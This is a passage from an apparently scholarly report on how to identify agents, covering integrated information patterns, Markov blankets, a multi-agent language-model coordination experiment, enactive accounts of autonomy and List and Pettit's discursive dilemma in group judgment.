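### Patterns whose parts make one another likely

In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani object that Krakauer and colleagues' measures average over all possible histories, and so assign the same variables to the individual in every history. Living things are hard to follow with a fixed list of variables. For example, if the continents lay a little differently, a given bacterium might be somewhere else or might never have existed.

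Their alternative starts from patterns. A pattern is a set of definite values at definite places and times, such as a soap bubble here now and a little higher a second later. In *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017) begin from the intuition that the two halves of a bubble belong together in a way that half a bubble and a piece of rock do not. They count a pattern as an entity if every part of it makes the other parts more probable. To test this, one divides the pattern x into parts x₁ to xₖ and calculates

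$$\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots p(x_k)}.$$

If the parts are independent, the result is zero. Biehl and colleagues repeat the calculation for every possible division of the pattern and keep the lowest result, a procedure they took from the work behind integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. If the lowest result is above zero, the pattern has complete local integration.

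The criterion also covers persistence, because the parts can lie at different times. In some grid simulations, small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, and two of them can collide and leave a third. The criterion could in principle show whether one glider absorbed the other or both disappeared and a new one formed. Nobody has done the calculation, because it would take an enormous amount of computation. A pattern of only 20 cells has about 52 trillion possible divisions. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, worked out the entities in two systems, each with two variables and three time steps, and some of the results were counterintuitive.

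The staircase light also passes this test. The pattern "both switches up, light off" has a probability of one quarter. The probabilities of its parts multiply to one eighth however you divide it, so every division gives one bit.

Biehl would accept this, since he does not equate entities with agents. He planned to find the entities first and then ask which of them perceive, act and pursue goals. Soap bubbles satisfy the criterion, and the first paper meant it to cover rocks and crystals as well. The halves of a bubble make each other likely, but the criterion does not require the parts to sustain one another, as operational closure does.

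Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, define action by comparing possible histories. An entity acts at a given moment if a different entity could have been in the same place, with exactly the same surroundings, and gone on to do something else. It would then be impossible to predict from the surroundings which would happen. On its own, this definition would count purely random events as actions. Biehl and Polani rely on the definitions of entities and goals to exclude them, but they say that they have no formal definition of goals, and Biehl's thesis does not supply one either. Having goals is what separates an agent from a bubble, so their attempt to build agents out of integrated patterns remains incomplete.

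### Markov blankets

Another approach looks for the boundary directly. According to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for the complete set of variables that matter when one draws conclusions about some chosen "internal" variables. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) gives the condition for a blanket b between internal variables μ and external variables η:

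$$P(\eta,\mu\mid b) = P(\eta\mid b)\,P(\mu\mid b).$$

Someone who knows the state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. For example, traders in a sealed room might learn about the market only from price screens and affect it only through their orders. The screens and orders would then form a blanket, and anyone with a complete record of both could learn nothing more about the room by studying the market.

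These blankets are central to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. In Baltieri's summary, the blanket separates a thing's internal states from external ones, and the thing behaves as if it were making approximate statistical inferences about what lies outside. If that is right, finding a blanket would be a big step towards finding an agent.

But Markov blankets also occur in systems that nobody considers agents. Suppose three dominoes stand in a row, and the third can fall only if the second hits it. Once we know whether the second domino fell, knowing whether the first fell doesn't help us predict whether the third will. The second domino is therefore a Markov blanket between the other two, even though the third is not an agent with a boundary.

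*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg and colleagues, makes the best-known objection. It distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world, such as the edge of a cell. A scientist may find a blanket in a model she uses to draw conclusions about a system, but this doesn't show that the system has a physical boundary there, or that the system itself is drawing conclusions about what lies beyond it. In the domino example, the blanket depends on which three events the modeller chose to include.

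*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two kinds of blanket are the same construct in different mathematical settings, one for static statistical inference and the other for systems that change randomly over time. That may well be true of the mathematics, but it does not answer the worry, because a model of a changing system is still a model, and someone has to show that its variables match real divisions. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction and the danger of treating one kind of blanket as the other. They also distinguish a literal reading, in which a blanket is a real boundary, from a more cautious one, in which it usefully approximates a real boundary. The cautious reading seems more defensible, but it makes each blanket a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

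A separate dispute concerns how common blankets are. Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that some interesting systems have none, so the free energy principle cannot describe them. One difficulty is that some boundaries, such as a candle flame's, keep changing. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers with a mathematical result that the probability of finding a blanket between subsets of a system approaches one as the system gains variables. The result applies to "soft" blankets, which do not completely seal off the inside. This defends the principle's scope but makes blankets much less useful for identifying agents, because if nearly every large system has a blanket, having one tells us almost nothing about whether the system has goals.

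*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection* describes a method for finding blankets in data and classifying the objects inside them. The method counts two objects as equivalent if replacing the first's internal variables with the second's would not change how the boundary tends to behave. This makes sense in physics, where an object's contents often matter only through their effects. For agency, it brings back the problem of Block's conversation machine. If the machine's typed replies had the same statistics as a person's, the two would count as equivalent for the length of the conversation, even though the person has beliefs and the machine has only a list of replies.

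### Ten language models and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies measures of synergy to one of this report's harder cases, a team of language models. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played a guessing game in which each copy proposed a whole number and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The copies could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many others were playing. After each round they all received the same message, either "too high" or "too low".

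Copies that all respond alike do badly at this game. If the target is 62 and all ten guess 5, the total is 50. If they all react to "too low" by guessing 7, the total is 70, and they can alternate between too low and too high indefinitely. Ten identical whole numbers always add to a multiple of ten, so the group cannot reach 62 until some members guess differently from the rest.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first set explained only the game. The second also gave each copy a persona, with a name, age, occupation, personality and values. The third kept the persona and added an instruction to think about what the other players might do.

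To look for synergy, Riedl recorded how far the group's total missed the target in each round, V, and how far each copy's guess lay from an equal share of the target, X. One test compares what the group's present error reveals about its next error with what the individual guesses reveal about it:

$$I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

A positive result means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the individual guesses do, even when their separate contributions are added together. Redundancy lowers the result because the sum counts shared information once for every copy that carries it. A second test measures how much synergistic information two copies' guesses carry about their next guesses. A third measures how much three copies' guesses jointly reveal about the group's next error. For comparison, Riedl repeated the tests on data shuffled to remove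 either the copies' stable identities or the timing between them.

Riedl found synergy on the first two tests under all three sets of instructions, but the evidence comes from the groups taken together, and no single group can be called synergistic with confidence. On the first test, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, no more than one would expect by chance if no group had any synergy. The pooled result was far stronger, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, and the typical score stayed above zero after Riedl corrected for bias.

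The instructions changed how the copies coordinated. The guesses of three copies reliably predicted the group's next error only when the copies were told to think about the other players. Even then, the best pair among the three predicted it about as well as all three. Personas made the copies differ more consistently, with some regularly guessing low, and the extra instruction increased these differences. Yet the three kinds of group hit the target about equally often.

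Synergy and redundancy together predicted which groups would succeed (p = 0.014), though neither did alone. Riedl estimates that each increased the benefit of the other by 27 per cent, and suggests that redundancy reflects alignment on a common goal while synergy reflects complementary roles. This is plausible, since a group of identical guessers can win this game only if the target happens to suit them. The causal evidence is weaker, because the estimated effect of the third set of instructions on success, by way of synergy, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). Riedl also notes that synergy and redundancy develop alongside performance, which makes their effects hard to separate.

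Three other large models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, gave broadly similar results. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. All the evidence comes from one game, which suits the measures unusually well because it rewards the complementary behaviour they detect.

Riedl describes the groups given the third set of instructions as integrated and goal-directed units, but warns against inferring sophisticated cognition or consciousness from their synergy. Synergy concerns how parts relate to a whole, and it also arises in simple systems, such as models of contagion.

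In their October 2026 paper, Riedl and Rosas use the experiment again to argue that, in general, a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Perfectly synchronised clones cannot meet this standard, because each provides the same information as the others. A team of identical language models therefore needs some source of difference, such as personas or different things to read. They too treat redundancy in the guessing game as alignment with the goal and synergy as a division of roles.

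The measurements alone do not support that reading of redundancy, since the opposed thermostats are fully redundant but have conflicting targets. In the guessing game, there is separate evidence of a common goal, because Riedl's instructions gave every copy the same one. But members can share a goal without the group having a goal of its own. The strangers who form a human chain to save a drowning child share a goal and take complementary positions, yet Pettit does not count them as a single agent. The experiment did not test what a group would do if its task changed or if some copies received conflicting instructions.

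Riedl and Rosas say that any such result depends on the researcher's choice of parts, outcome, timescale and rule for redundancy. They also report synergy at different scales. Inside a single language model, synergy is concentrated in the middle layers, and disabling the more synergistic components harms performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. People working with an AI system improved on questions that neither could solve alone, which Riedl and Rosas also attribute to synergy. If there is synergy within one model, among ten models, and between a person and a model, we cannot use its presence to determine which of these is a single agent.

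### From integration to agency

A high integration score means that, for the chosen variables, describing the components one at a time will miss something about the whole. That is a good reason to study a swarm or a team of models as a unit. It may also be the first sign that the unit is an agent, because agents can also produce synergy.

Suppose Pettit's bottle-righting robot has a second possible goal, to lay bottles on their sides, and a coin toss each morning decides which goal it has that day. Each bottle is equally likely to start upright or on its side, and the robot moves it only when its position conflicts with the goal. Knowing only how the robot represents the bottle, or only its goal, doesn't help predict whether it will move the bottle, but knowing both allows a certain prediction. The robot's action is the exclusive-or of its representation and its goal, so its scores are the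 same as the staircase light's, with 0 bits for each alone and 1 bit for both together.

The robot's states differ from the staircase switches in what they do. One state tracks the bottle, the other sets what the robot tries to bring about, and the two would still work together if the bottle were taller or farther away. Neither switch tracks anything or sets a target. Mutual information cannot be used to detect this difference because it depends only on how often each combination of states occurs.

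A low score is equally poor evidence against agency. The robot Pettit describes has one goal that never changes, so the goal has zero entropy and carries no information about anything. In records of this robot, the bottle's position alone would predict the robot's action, with no synergy between representation and goal. Yet the robot is no less an agent than the one whose goal depends on a coin. To detect the goal, a researcher would have to change it and see what the robot did next.

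## Systems that maintain themselves

Pettit's bottle-righting robot got its goal from whoever built it. It can fail at that goal and still exist, whereas a bacterium that swims away from its food starves. Researchers in the "enactive" tradition, which grew out of work by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, think this difference makes the bacterium an agent and the robot only something people describe as one. On their account, an agent marks itself off from its surroundings, instead of leaving an observer to draw its boundary, and its goals come from its own need to survive.

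### Loops that keep themselves going

Maturana and Varela began with the living cell. Reactions inside the cell produce and repair its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. They called this organisation autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a network of processes makes its own components, including its boundary.

Varela later found a similar pattern in nervous systems and immune networks. Without the chemistry, the pattern is operational closure, in which a system's processes sustain one another. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, gives the simplest case, in which process A sustains process B, B sustains C, and C sustains A. In a plant, for example, the roots draw up water, the stem carries it to the leaves, and the leaves make the sugar that the roots live on.

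*The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012) describes how a scientist could find such a loop. She interferes with one process at a time and watches the others. Turning a thermostat's dial makes a room warmer or cooler, which is only a contextual effect. Unplugging the air conditioner ends temperature control, which is an enabling effect. Whenever stopping one process also stops another, she draws an arrow from the first to the second. A set of processes is operationally closed if each has an arrow arriving from another member and an arrow leading to another member. Sunlight has an arrow to a plant but none coming back, so the sun is outside the loop, even though the plant cannot live without it.

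Taken literally, this definition also counts two plants in separate gardens as one closed network, because every process in the pair has the arrows the definition requires. An easy fix is to require a path of arrows from each process to every other.

Many feedback loops fail the test because their parts affect each other without keeping each other going. Each of the opposed thermostats changes how hard the other works, but if someone unplugs the cooler, the heater keeps running.

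The closure requirement can also be too easy to meet. A crystal seems to meet it because its molecules hold one another in place, but once formed, a crystal doesn't have to do anything to persist. Enactivists therefore also require precariousness, meaning that each process in the network would stop or run down without the network's support. The roots of an ordinary plant are precarious because they need sugar from the leaves. If a gardener fed them sugar through a tube and they could outlive the leaves, they would not be precarious in those circumstances. Di Paolo and Thompson call a system autonomous if it is both operationally closed and precarious.

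An autonomous system may still be unable to adjust when its surroundings change. Adaptivity is the capacity to detect whether conditions are getting better or worse for the system and to respond in a way that helps it survive. Autopoiesis does not guarantee adaptivity. Thompson (2011) describes synthetic vesicles, tiny bubbles that produce their own membrane and mend breaks in it, but have no metabolism and cannot adapt. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that even autocatalysis, in which the product of a reaction speeds up that same reaction, meets the defining features of autopoiesis. If he is right, a system can produce itself and still be far from having goals.

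### Three conditions for an agent

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the best-known enactive definition of agency, which requires individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Barzegar and colleagues reject this definition as too demanding.

Individuality means that the system itself determines what belongs to it. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone works there, whereas a cell's own processes separate it from its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that if an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This regress shows only that some agents must draw their own boundaries, since a person who draws her own could also draw a robot's.

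Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity and does not merely undergo what happens to it. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q.$$

Q stands for the conditions that govern how the system and its environment affect each other, and p for those that the system changes during some period T. The first two equations treat system and environment alike. The third is asymmetric because the change depends on the system alone. A diver who jumps from a cliff uses a few muscle movements to go from standing to free fall. Someone who slips off the same cliff falls in nearly the same way, so a statistical comparison would probably not distinguish jumping from slipping. Checking who supplies the energy would not identify action either, because a gliding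 bird is acting even though the wind supplies most of the energy.

Normativity means that the system regulates its interactions by its own norms, which it can meet or fail to meet. A planet does not qualify, because it cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of Parkinson's disease satisfy the first two conditions because they begin in the patient's own body, but they are not actions because they serve none of the patient's norms. Conversely, when a mother cat pulls her kitten close on a cold night, the kitten gets the warmth it needs, but the mother is the one acting.

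A bacterium that swims towards sugar because its metabolism requires sugar meets all three conditions. Metabolism seems to guide some bacteria in this way. Di Paolo and Thompson report that some species are not attracted to chemicals they cannot metabolise, even when those chemicals resemble food and excite their sensors.

The bacterium has a norm because running out of food would destroy it. It doesn't have to represent sugar or a goal, which List and Pettit's definition would require. An agent doesn't have to be alive either. The processes that sustain one another could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits, so groups are at least candidates.

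### The flock and the colony

In 1987 Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds fly in a lifelike flock if each follows three rules: avoid collisions, match the velocity of the others, and keep towards the centre of the group. *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* (Stapleton and Froese, 2015) applies the three conditions to such a flock.

Whether the flock counts as an individual remains open. It does not produce its birds and has no membrane, but only autopoiesis would require either, and its pattern seems to exist whether or not anyone is watching. The flock probably satisfies interactional asymmetry, since it moves itself rather than simply being pushed by the wind.

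The flock fails on normativity because nothing in the birds' rules responds to whether the flock is about to break up. If it scattered and every bird flew on safely alone, no need would have gone unmet. Stapleton and Froese reach the same verdict for a weaker reason. They argue that the flock exists only while the birds follow all three rules. Since those rules are its only internal workings, it could not change them to adapt without ceasing to exist. But birds could give more weight to the centring rule when a hawk appears and less when it leaves, and they would remain a flock throughout.

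An ant or bee colony meets each condition better than a flock does. Its members are so specialised in body and task that they cannot survive alone, and they use chemical markers to tell nestmates from outsiders. The colony also raises new members to fill particular roles. It satisfies interactional asymmetry more clearly because it reshapes its surroundings into a place to live and breed. It does better on normativity because its members respond to food stores, outside threats and nest temperature in ways that keep these conditions within the range the colony can survive. Guards die defending the entrance against intruders, much as some white blood cells die defending a body.

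The two thermostats also kept a temperature steady, but neither would have been damaged if the room had frozen. An overheated nest can kill a colony's young, and without young the colony dies out. This gives enactivists a reason to say the colony has a norm for temperature, even if no ant or bee represents one.

Stapleton and Froese call the ant colony perhaps the clearest example of genuine collective agency, but they question whether it is integrated tightly enough, because only behaviour holds it together. When a colony moves to a new nest, each ant walks there separately, and the colony has no movement of its own. A human body may have the opposite problem as a collective agent. It controls its cells so strictly, even making some of them destroy themselves, that the cells may no longer be agents. Stapleton and Froese conclude that agency is a matter of degree, for both wholes and their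 parts, with flocks at one end, bodies at the other and colonies in between.

The worry about movement does not seem very serious. Stop signals help a honeybee swarm settle its disagreements, and the swarm then flies to one tree. Each bee uses her own wings, but her destination depends on what the whole swarm has done. None of the three conditions requires the parts to be physically attached.

### Why a firm qualifies and a reading group does not

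Lewis-Martin extends the enactive account to human organisations, focusing on individuality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, in which John and Jane decide to paint their house together. Tuomela counts them as a group agent because they and others regard them as a group. Lewis-Martin disagrees because Jane can carry on painting if John injures himself, so his work does not sustain hers and there is no closed loop.

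Suppose they start a painting company. John finds customers and books the jobs, and Jane does the painting. Jane needs the bookings to have work, and the bookings only bring in money if she does the painting, so each half of this loop would soon stop without the other. The company can also replace either of them, much as Apple carried on after Steve Jobs died. But if John leaves and Jane takes over his work, the group agent is gone and there is just one person with a business.

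Lewis-Martin thinks reading groups, circles of friends and couples differ from firms because what they do depends on what their members want to do together. A firm's goals can diverge from those of its staff, which is why strikes make sense, and its staff need not know its overall aims. Machines can take over some of the roles, so booking software could be as much a part of the painting company as John was.

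Laws and customers are outside the firm, although it needs both. Lewis-Martin compares the legal protection of private property to the sunlight that plants need, because the protection makes the firm possible but does not depend on the firm. Minimum wage laws, which limit what the firm can do, are also part of its environment. Customers are like an animal's food, which comes from outside the animal.

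The comparison works better for laws than for customers. Property law would survive the closure of a painting company. But a customer's repeat orders keep the company going and would stop if it closed, so the arrows run in both directions. The customer and Jane would both still exist after the closure, so that does not distinguish them. Lewis-Martin makes the problem harder by counting students as part of a university, although many of them pay for its services much as customers do. The relevant difference may be that universities and firms assign tasks to students and employees and hold them to those tasks. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it depends on who has authority over whom, which the arrows do not show.

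A related objection is that firms do not produce people. As Tomczyk reports, John Mingers argues that the members of a group are products of biology and can belong to several groups at once, so it is unclear how they could form the boundary of a self-producing system. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had proposed that the components of a social system are communications, each of which leads to others. Mingers replies that this does not explain the role of the people who communicate. A simpler answer is that operational closure, unlike autopoiesis, requires only that processes sustain one another. The relevant process is Jane's work for the company, which did not exist before the company, although Jane herself did.

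A firm can plausibly meet the other two conditions. It looks for customers, changes its prices and hires staff, so it is a source of activity. It also has to earn enough to stay in business, and it can do this well or badly. Lewis-Martin illustrates how survival depends on adapting with the examples of Netflix and the video rental chain Blockbuster.

Barandiaran and colleagues also require that the regulation belong to the system as a whole. A component that imposes a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system acts on the system from outside. A founder who decided everything and ignored falling sales and unhappy staff would therefore be more like a puppeteer than a part of the company. The company itself would have a better claim to agency if sales figures, complaints and staff departures changed its course.

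Even then, the claim would be limited. Rust (2023) argues that if institutions are agents at all, they have a minimal form of agency, not the full intentional kind that people have.

### Storms and whole economies

Hurricanes are a harder case for the account than crystals. Wind blowing over a warm sea picks up moisture, the moisture releases heat as it condenses, the warmed air rises, and the drop in pressure draws in more wind. Each process sustains the next, and each would die away without the others. A hurricane is therefore operationally closed and precarious, yet nobody thinks it has goals.

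Enactivists can exclude a hurricane as an agent because it does not adapt. A hurricane that drifts over cold water weakens, but nothing in it registers the change and steers it back to warm water. Tomczyk mentions a similar proposal by Howard Pattee, that a system acts only if it can select between alternatives. Mossio and Bich (2014), who explain goal-directedness in terms of closure, say the status of self-organising physical systems like hurricanes remains controversial.

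An entire economy is a harder case because it easily passes the first test. Farms feed miners, mines supply steelworks, and steelworks supply the makers of the tractors that farms use. None of these industries could continue for long without the rest. The bond market also passes in a weak sense, since nobody can sell a bond without a buyer. But Lewis-Martin treats talk of what "the market" demands as shorthand, as most newspaper readers do. He cannot rely on closure to support that view.

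The case against counting the economy as an agent has to come from normativity. Prices respond to what buyers will pay, whether or not the economy is in danger. This can help the economy survive an oil shortage, because the price rises and people use less. It can also make a crisis worse, as when investors sell because prices are falling and push them down further. A central bank that watches for signs of collapse and lends to failing banks is more like the colony's defences, so an economy that has one is closer to being an agent than one without.

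Mossio and Bich would probably reject the argument at an earlier step. They allow that an ecosystem might achieve closure but consider closure outside biology highly unlikely. This stricter standard would exclude both the economy and the painting company. It is hard to find a reading of closure that admits firms but excludes the economies they belong to.

### Who chooses the processes

Enactivists want boundaries that do not depend on an observer, but an observer chooses which processes to study. In the reading group example, the members need one another if the scientist lists each member's process as "discussing the book", because nobody can hold a discussion alone, but not if she lists it as "reading the book".

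Tomczyk describes a similar objection by Fred Cummins about the kitten and its mother. If an observer treats the cat family as one system, the movement that warms the kitten comes from inside that system, and the family seems to meet all three conditions. The arrows do not obviously support his objection, since the kitten needs its mother but she could live without it. However, her milk production would stop if no kitten suckled, so an observer who lists that process will find arrows running both ways.

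Di Paolo and Thompson accept that the choice of processes is more or less arbitrary, but they deny that the result is. A scientist who ignores the cell's membrane will miss the loop between the membrane and the metabolism. Once she looks at both, whether they sustain each other is a matter of fact. Later discoveries may show that the network is larger than she thought, but the loop she found will still exist. Montévil and Mossio (2015) likewise present closure as a practical tool for marking boundaries between interacting biological systems.

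This is a good answer to the objection that observers invent the loops, but it helps less with counting agents, because real loops can overlap or lie inside one another. A supplier and the one factory that buys from it may each be closed, and so may the pair. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that autonomous systems can share the same material. Tomczyk concludes that the system's mechanism, its environment and the observer all help determine what counts as an autonomous agent, which gives up much of the idea that an agent draws its own boundary.

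### Whether survival is the only source of goals

If all goals come from a system's need to survive, many ordinary goals are hard to explain. Tomczyk points out that writing a book or voting does little to keep the body alive. Barrett raises a more general problem. When enactivists define their norms explicitly, the norms only rule out whatever would destroy the system and do not specify what it should do instead. A company might survive equally well by selling shoes or umbrellas, so its need to survive does not explain why it sells shoes.

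Barandiaran and colleagues reply that biological survival is only one kind of self-maintenance. Habits, social roles and ways of life can also sustain themselves, and each brings its own norms. An imbalance that the whole system works to correct also counts as a threat, even if it isn't deadly. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from simple protocells to human autonomy and describes agents as systems in which goals replace equilibria.

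This reply accommodates the novelist and the voter, but it makes a system's goal explain what counts as its survival, instead of the other way round. A shoe company that switched to umbrellas might keep its staff, bank account and name. To say that it had failed to maintain itself, one would have to treat its goal of selling shoes as part of what the company is.

The account may also exclude too much. Stapleton and Froese argue that in present teams of software programs, neither the programs nor the teams are agents, because people set their boundaries and goals. Di Paolo and Thompson doubt that an ordinary computer program could be fully autonomous, since it can simulate decay without being precarious itself. By this standard, a team of language models that revised its plans for a month until it finished a difficult project would have no goals of its own. But a system can have a goal that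 someone else gave it. If a state inside the system guides what it does, and would keep doing so after everyone had forgotten who set it, the goal is not just in the mind of an observer.

A system's goals can even conflict with its survival. Suppose a charity is founded to eradicate a disease, and its clinics, donors and staff sustain one another, so it is as good a candidate for autonomy as any firm. When the last patient recovers, the charity can close, as its founders intended, or look for another disease to fight. Closing would be a success if its goal was to end the disease, but a failure if its only norm was to survive. The way its parts sustain one another does not determine which goal it has.

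## Rational unity: when a group has beliefs and goals of its own

After a charity has eradicated the disease it was fighting, its trustees must answer several connected questions before it can close or find a new cause, such as whether the disease has really gone and whether the clinics could do as much good against another one. Each trustee may have a sensible set of answers, but the charity needs a single sensible set to make decisions such as whether to renew the clinics' leases. Taking a majority vote on each question can fail to produce one, even when every trustee reasons perfectly.

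### Consistent judges, inconsistent court

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit borrow one of their examples, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable if and only if a valid contract existed (p) and his behaviour would breach such a contract (q).

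| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the court's are not. The court accepts p (there was a contract) and q (the defendant breached it), but rejects "p and q". This happens because Judges 1 and 3 form the majority on the contract and Judges 2 and 3 form the majority on the breach, so only Judge 3 accepts both. The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes on liability alone.

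A group's views can differ even more from those of its members. List and Pettit describe workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Suppose there are three workers, and each rejects a different one of these claims but accepts the other two. Each claim then has majority support, yet all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

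Such contradictions need not be rare. If three judges each decided p and q by separate coin tosses, the court would contradict itself in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 per cent. In a very large court the figure would approach 25 per cent, because each premise would have an even chance of winning a majority, but only about a quarter of the judges would accept both. Among real judges, the figure depends on how their opinions cluster.

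### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma, and they prove that it is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider any rule that turns the judgments of two or more members into a set of judgments for the group, where the propositions at issue include at least p, q, "p and q", and "not both p and q". They assume that each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed, and they require the rule to produce group judgments that are too. A set of judgments is complete if it includes either each proposition at issue or its negation, consistent if it never includes both, and deductively closed if it includes every proposition at issue that follows from the others in the set.

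They then impose three conditions on the rule. Universal domain requires it to work for every combination of views that rational members might hold. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if members swap opinions, so nobody's judgment has special weight. Systematicity requires the group's verdict on a proposition to depend only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. The theorem is that no rule satisfies all three conditions and always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgments.

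The court's votes show why. Together, anonymity and systematicity make the verdict on a proposition depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both", so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the first two imply "p and q", which the third contradicts. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both", so completeness requires it to accept "p and q". But "p and q" implies p, which the court has rejected.

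The proof extends to any larger odd-numbered group by adding members in pairs. One member of each pair accepts p, q and "p and q", while the other rejects all three. Each pair adds one supporter to every proposition, so propositions that had equal support still do. The proof is easier for groups with an even number of members, since they can split equally between "p and q" and "not both". The rule must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

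The theorem rules out two-thirds majorities, unanimity and even a rule by which the minority wins. It depends heavily on systematicity, which List and Pettit admit is a demanding condition. A court has good reason to break this condition, because the law makes liability depend on the contract and the breach. The theorem leaves open that groups can be rational, but it shows that a group cannot rely on being rational if it decides every question separately and in the same way, however rational its members are and however closely they work together. Even a court, which is already a small integrated system, can lack a coherent view for anyone to act on.

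### What a group can give up

Groups do manage to hold consistent views, but each way of doing so has a drawback. Majority voting produces consistent judgments if members' opinions are similar enough in structure. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the group's judgments are the same as hers. The three judges cannot line up like this because each is alone on one of the three questions, so all three would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

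A group can also let one person decide. This makes consistency easy, but the group may then merely carry out that person's will, like the company whose founder decides everything. List and Pettit think a milder arrangement is common, in which directors have the authority to resolve contradictions as they arise, unless the shareholders revolt.

Requiring very large majorities prevents contradictions by leaving questions open. If a group has k propositions to decide, counting each proposition and its negation as one, it accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any one accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all. Because that member's beliefs are consistent, the accepted propositions are consistent too. The court has three propositions to decide, so it could accept one only if more than two-thirds of its judges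 did, which means all of them. It would have no view on the contract, the breach or the defendant's liability. List and Pettit doubt that a group could get much done in this state.

The remaining practical remedy is to vote on some propositions and derive the rest. A court that votes on the premises finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think he is not. The workers' company, using the same method, gives up a pay rise that every worker wants to keep. The company has a judgment of its own in a clear sense, because the judgment follows from other things the company accepts and no member shares it. But members must agree on which propositions are the premises. One trustee may use her view of the clinics to decide whether the charity should continue, while another is so sure it should continue that he would rather change his view of the clinics.

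### Feedback about what the group thinks

The 2011 book *Group Agency*, by the same two philosophers, describes a more flexible method called the straw-vote procedure. Members take a majority vote on each question as it comes up, and someone checks the result against the judgments the group has already made. The result stands unless it conflicts with them, in which case the members treat the vote as provisional, look at all the clashing judgments, and decide together which one to give up. They may reverse the latest vote or one from months before.

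In the 2002 paper, List and Pettit mention a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. In an invented version of this case, the budget surplus will pay for the tax cut or the defence spending but not both, and the party has three wings of equal size. The first wing wants both policies and accepts cuts elsewhere to pay for them. The second wants only the tax cut, and the third only the defence spending. Majority votes commit the party to cutting taxes and spending more on defence without cutting other spending, which it cannot afford.

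The party secretary points this out, and the members vote on what to revise. At first each wing proposes dropping the policy it dislikes, so the vote is a three-way tie. The first wing then decides it cares more about defence than about taxes, and sides with the third. The party drops its tax cut, even though two-thirds of its members still favour one. If the first wing had cared more about taxes, the party would have a different programme. If no wing had given way, the party would have no programme, so the procedure does not guarantee one.

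Market feedback, such as a higher bond price, leads each trader to reconsider what she herself will buy or sell. The party's feedback is a list of its own judgments, and members respond by changing what the party holds, often without changing their own minds. They correct an error that no member has made. The party's minutes can serve as the shared target that the opposed thermostats lacked, since members who disagree with the programme still campaign on it, and new members inherit it.

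Feedback about the group as a whole is not enough to give the group beliefs and goals of its own. In the guessing game with ten copies of a language model, "too high" and "too low" described the group's total, which no copy had chosen, but each copy used this feedback only to adjust its own guess. No copy had to help decide the group's answer and then stand by it.

Checking for contradictions is also not enough to make something an agent. Accounting software can reject entries that don't balance, but it has no aims for the company whose books it keeps. The party is a good candidate because it checks its judgments against one another as it tries to win office and carry out a programme.

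Pettit holds that people become a group agent by "collectivising reason", or undertaking to reason at the level of the group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that only an agent seems able to undertake this, so the group would already have to be an agent. This problem looks less troubling if the individuals take the first step. The strangers on the beach can agree to form a human chain without being a group agent, and people can likewise agree to keep minutes and be bound by them. The group's own reasoning starts later, when someone objects that a proposal contradicts the minutes and the others treat this as a reason against it.

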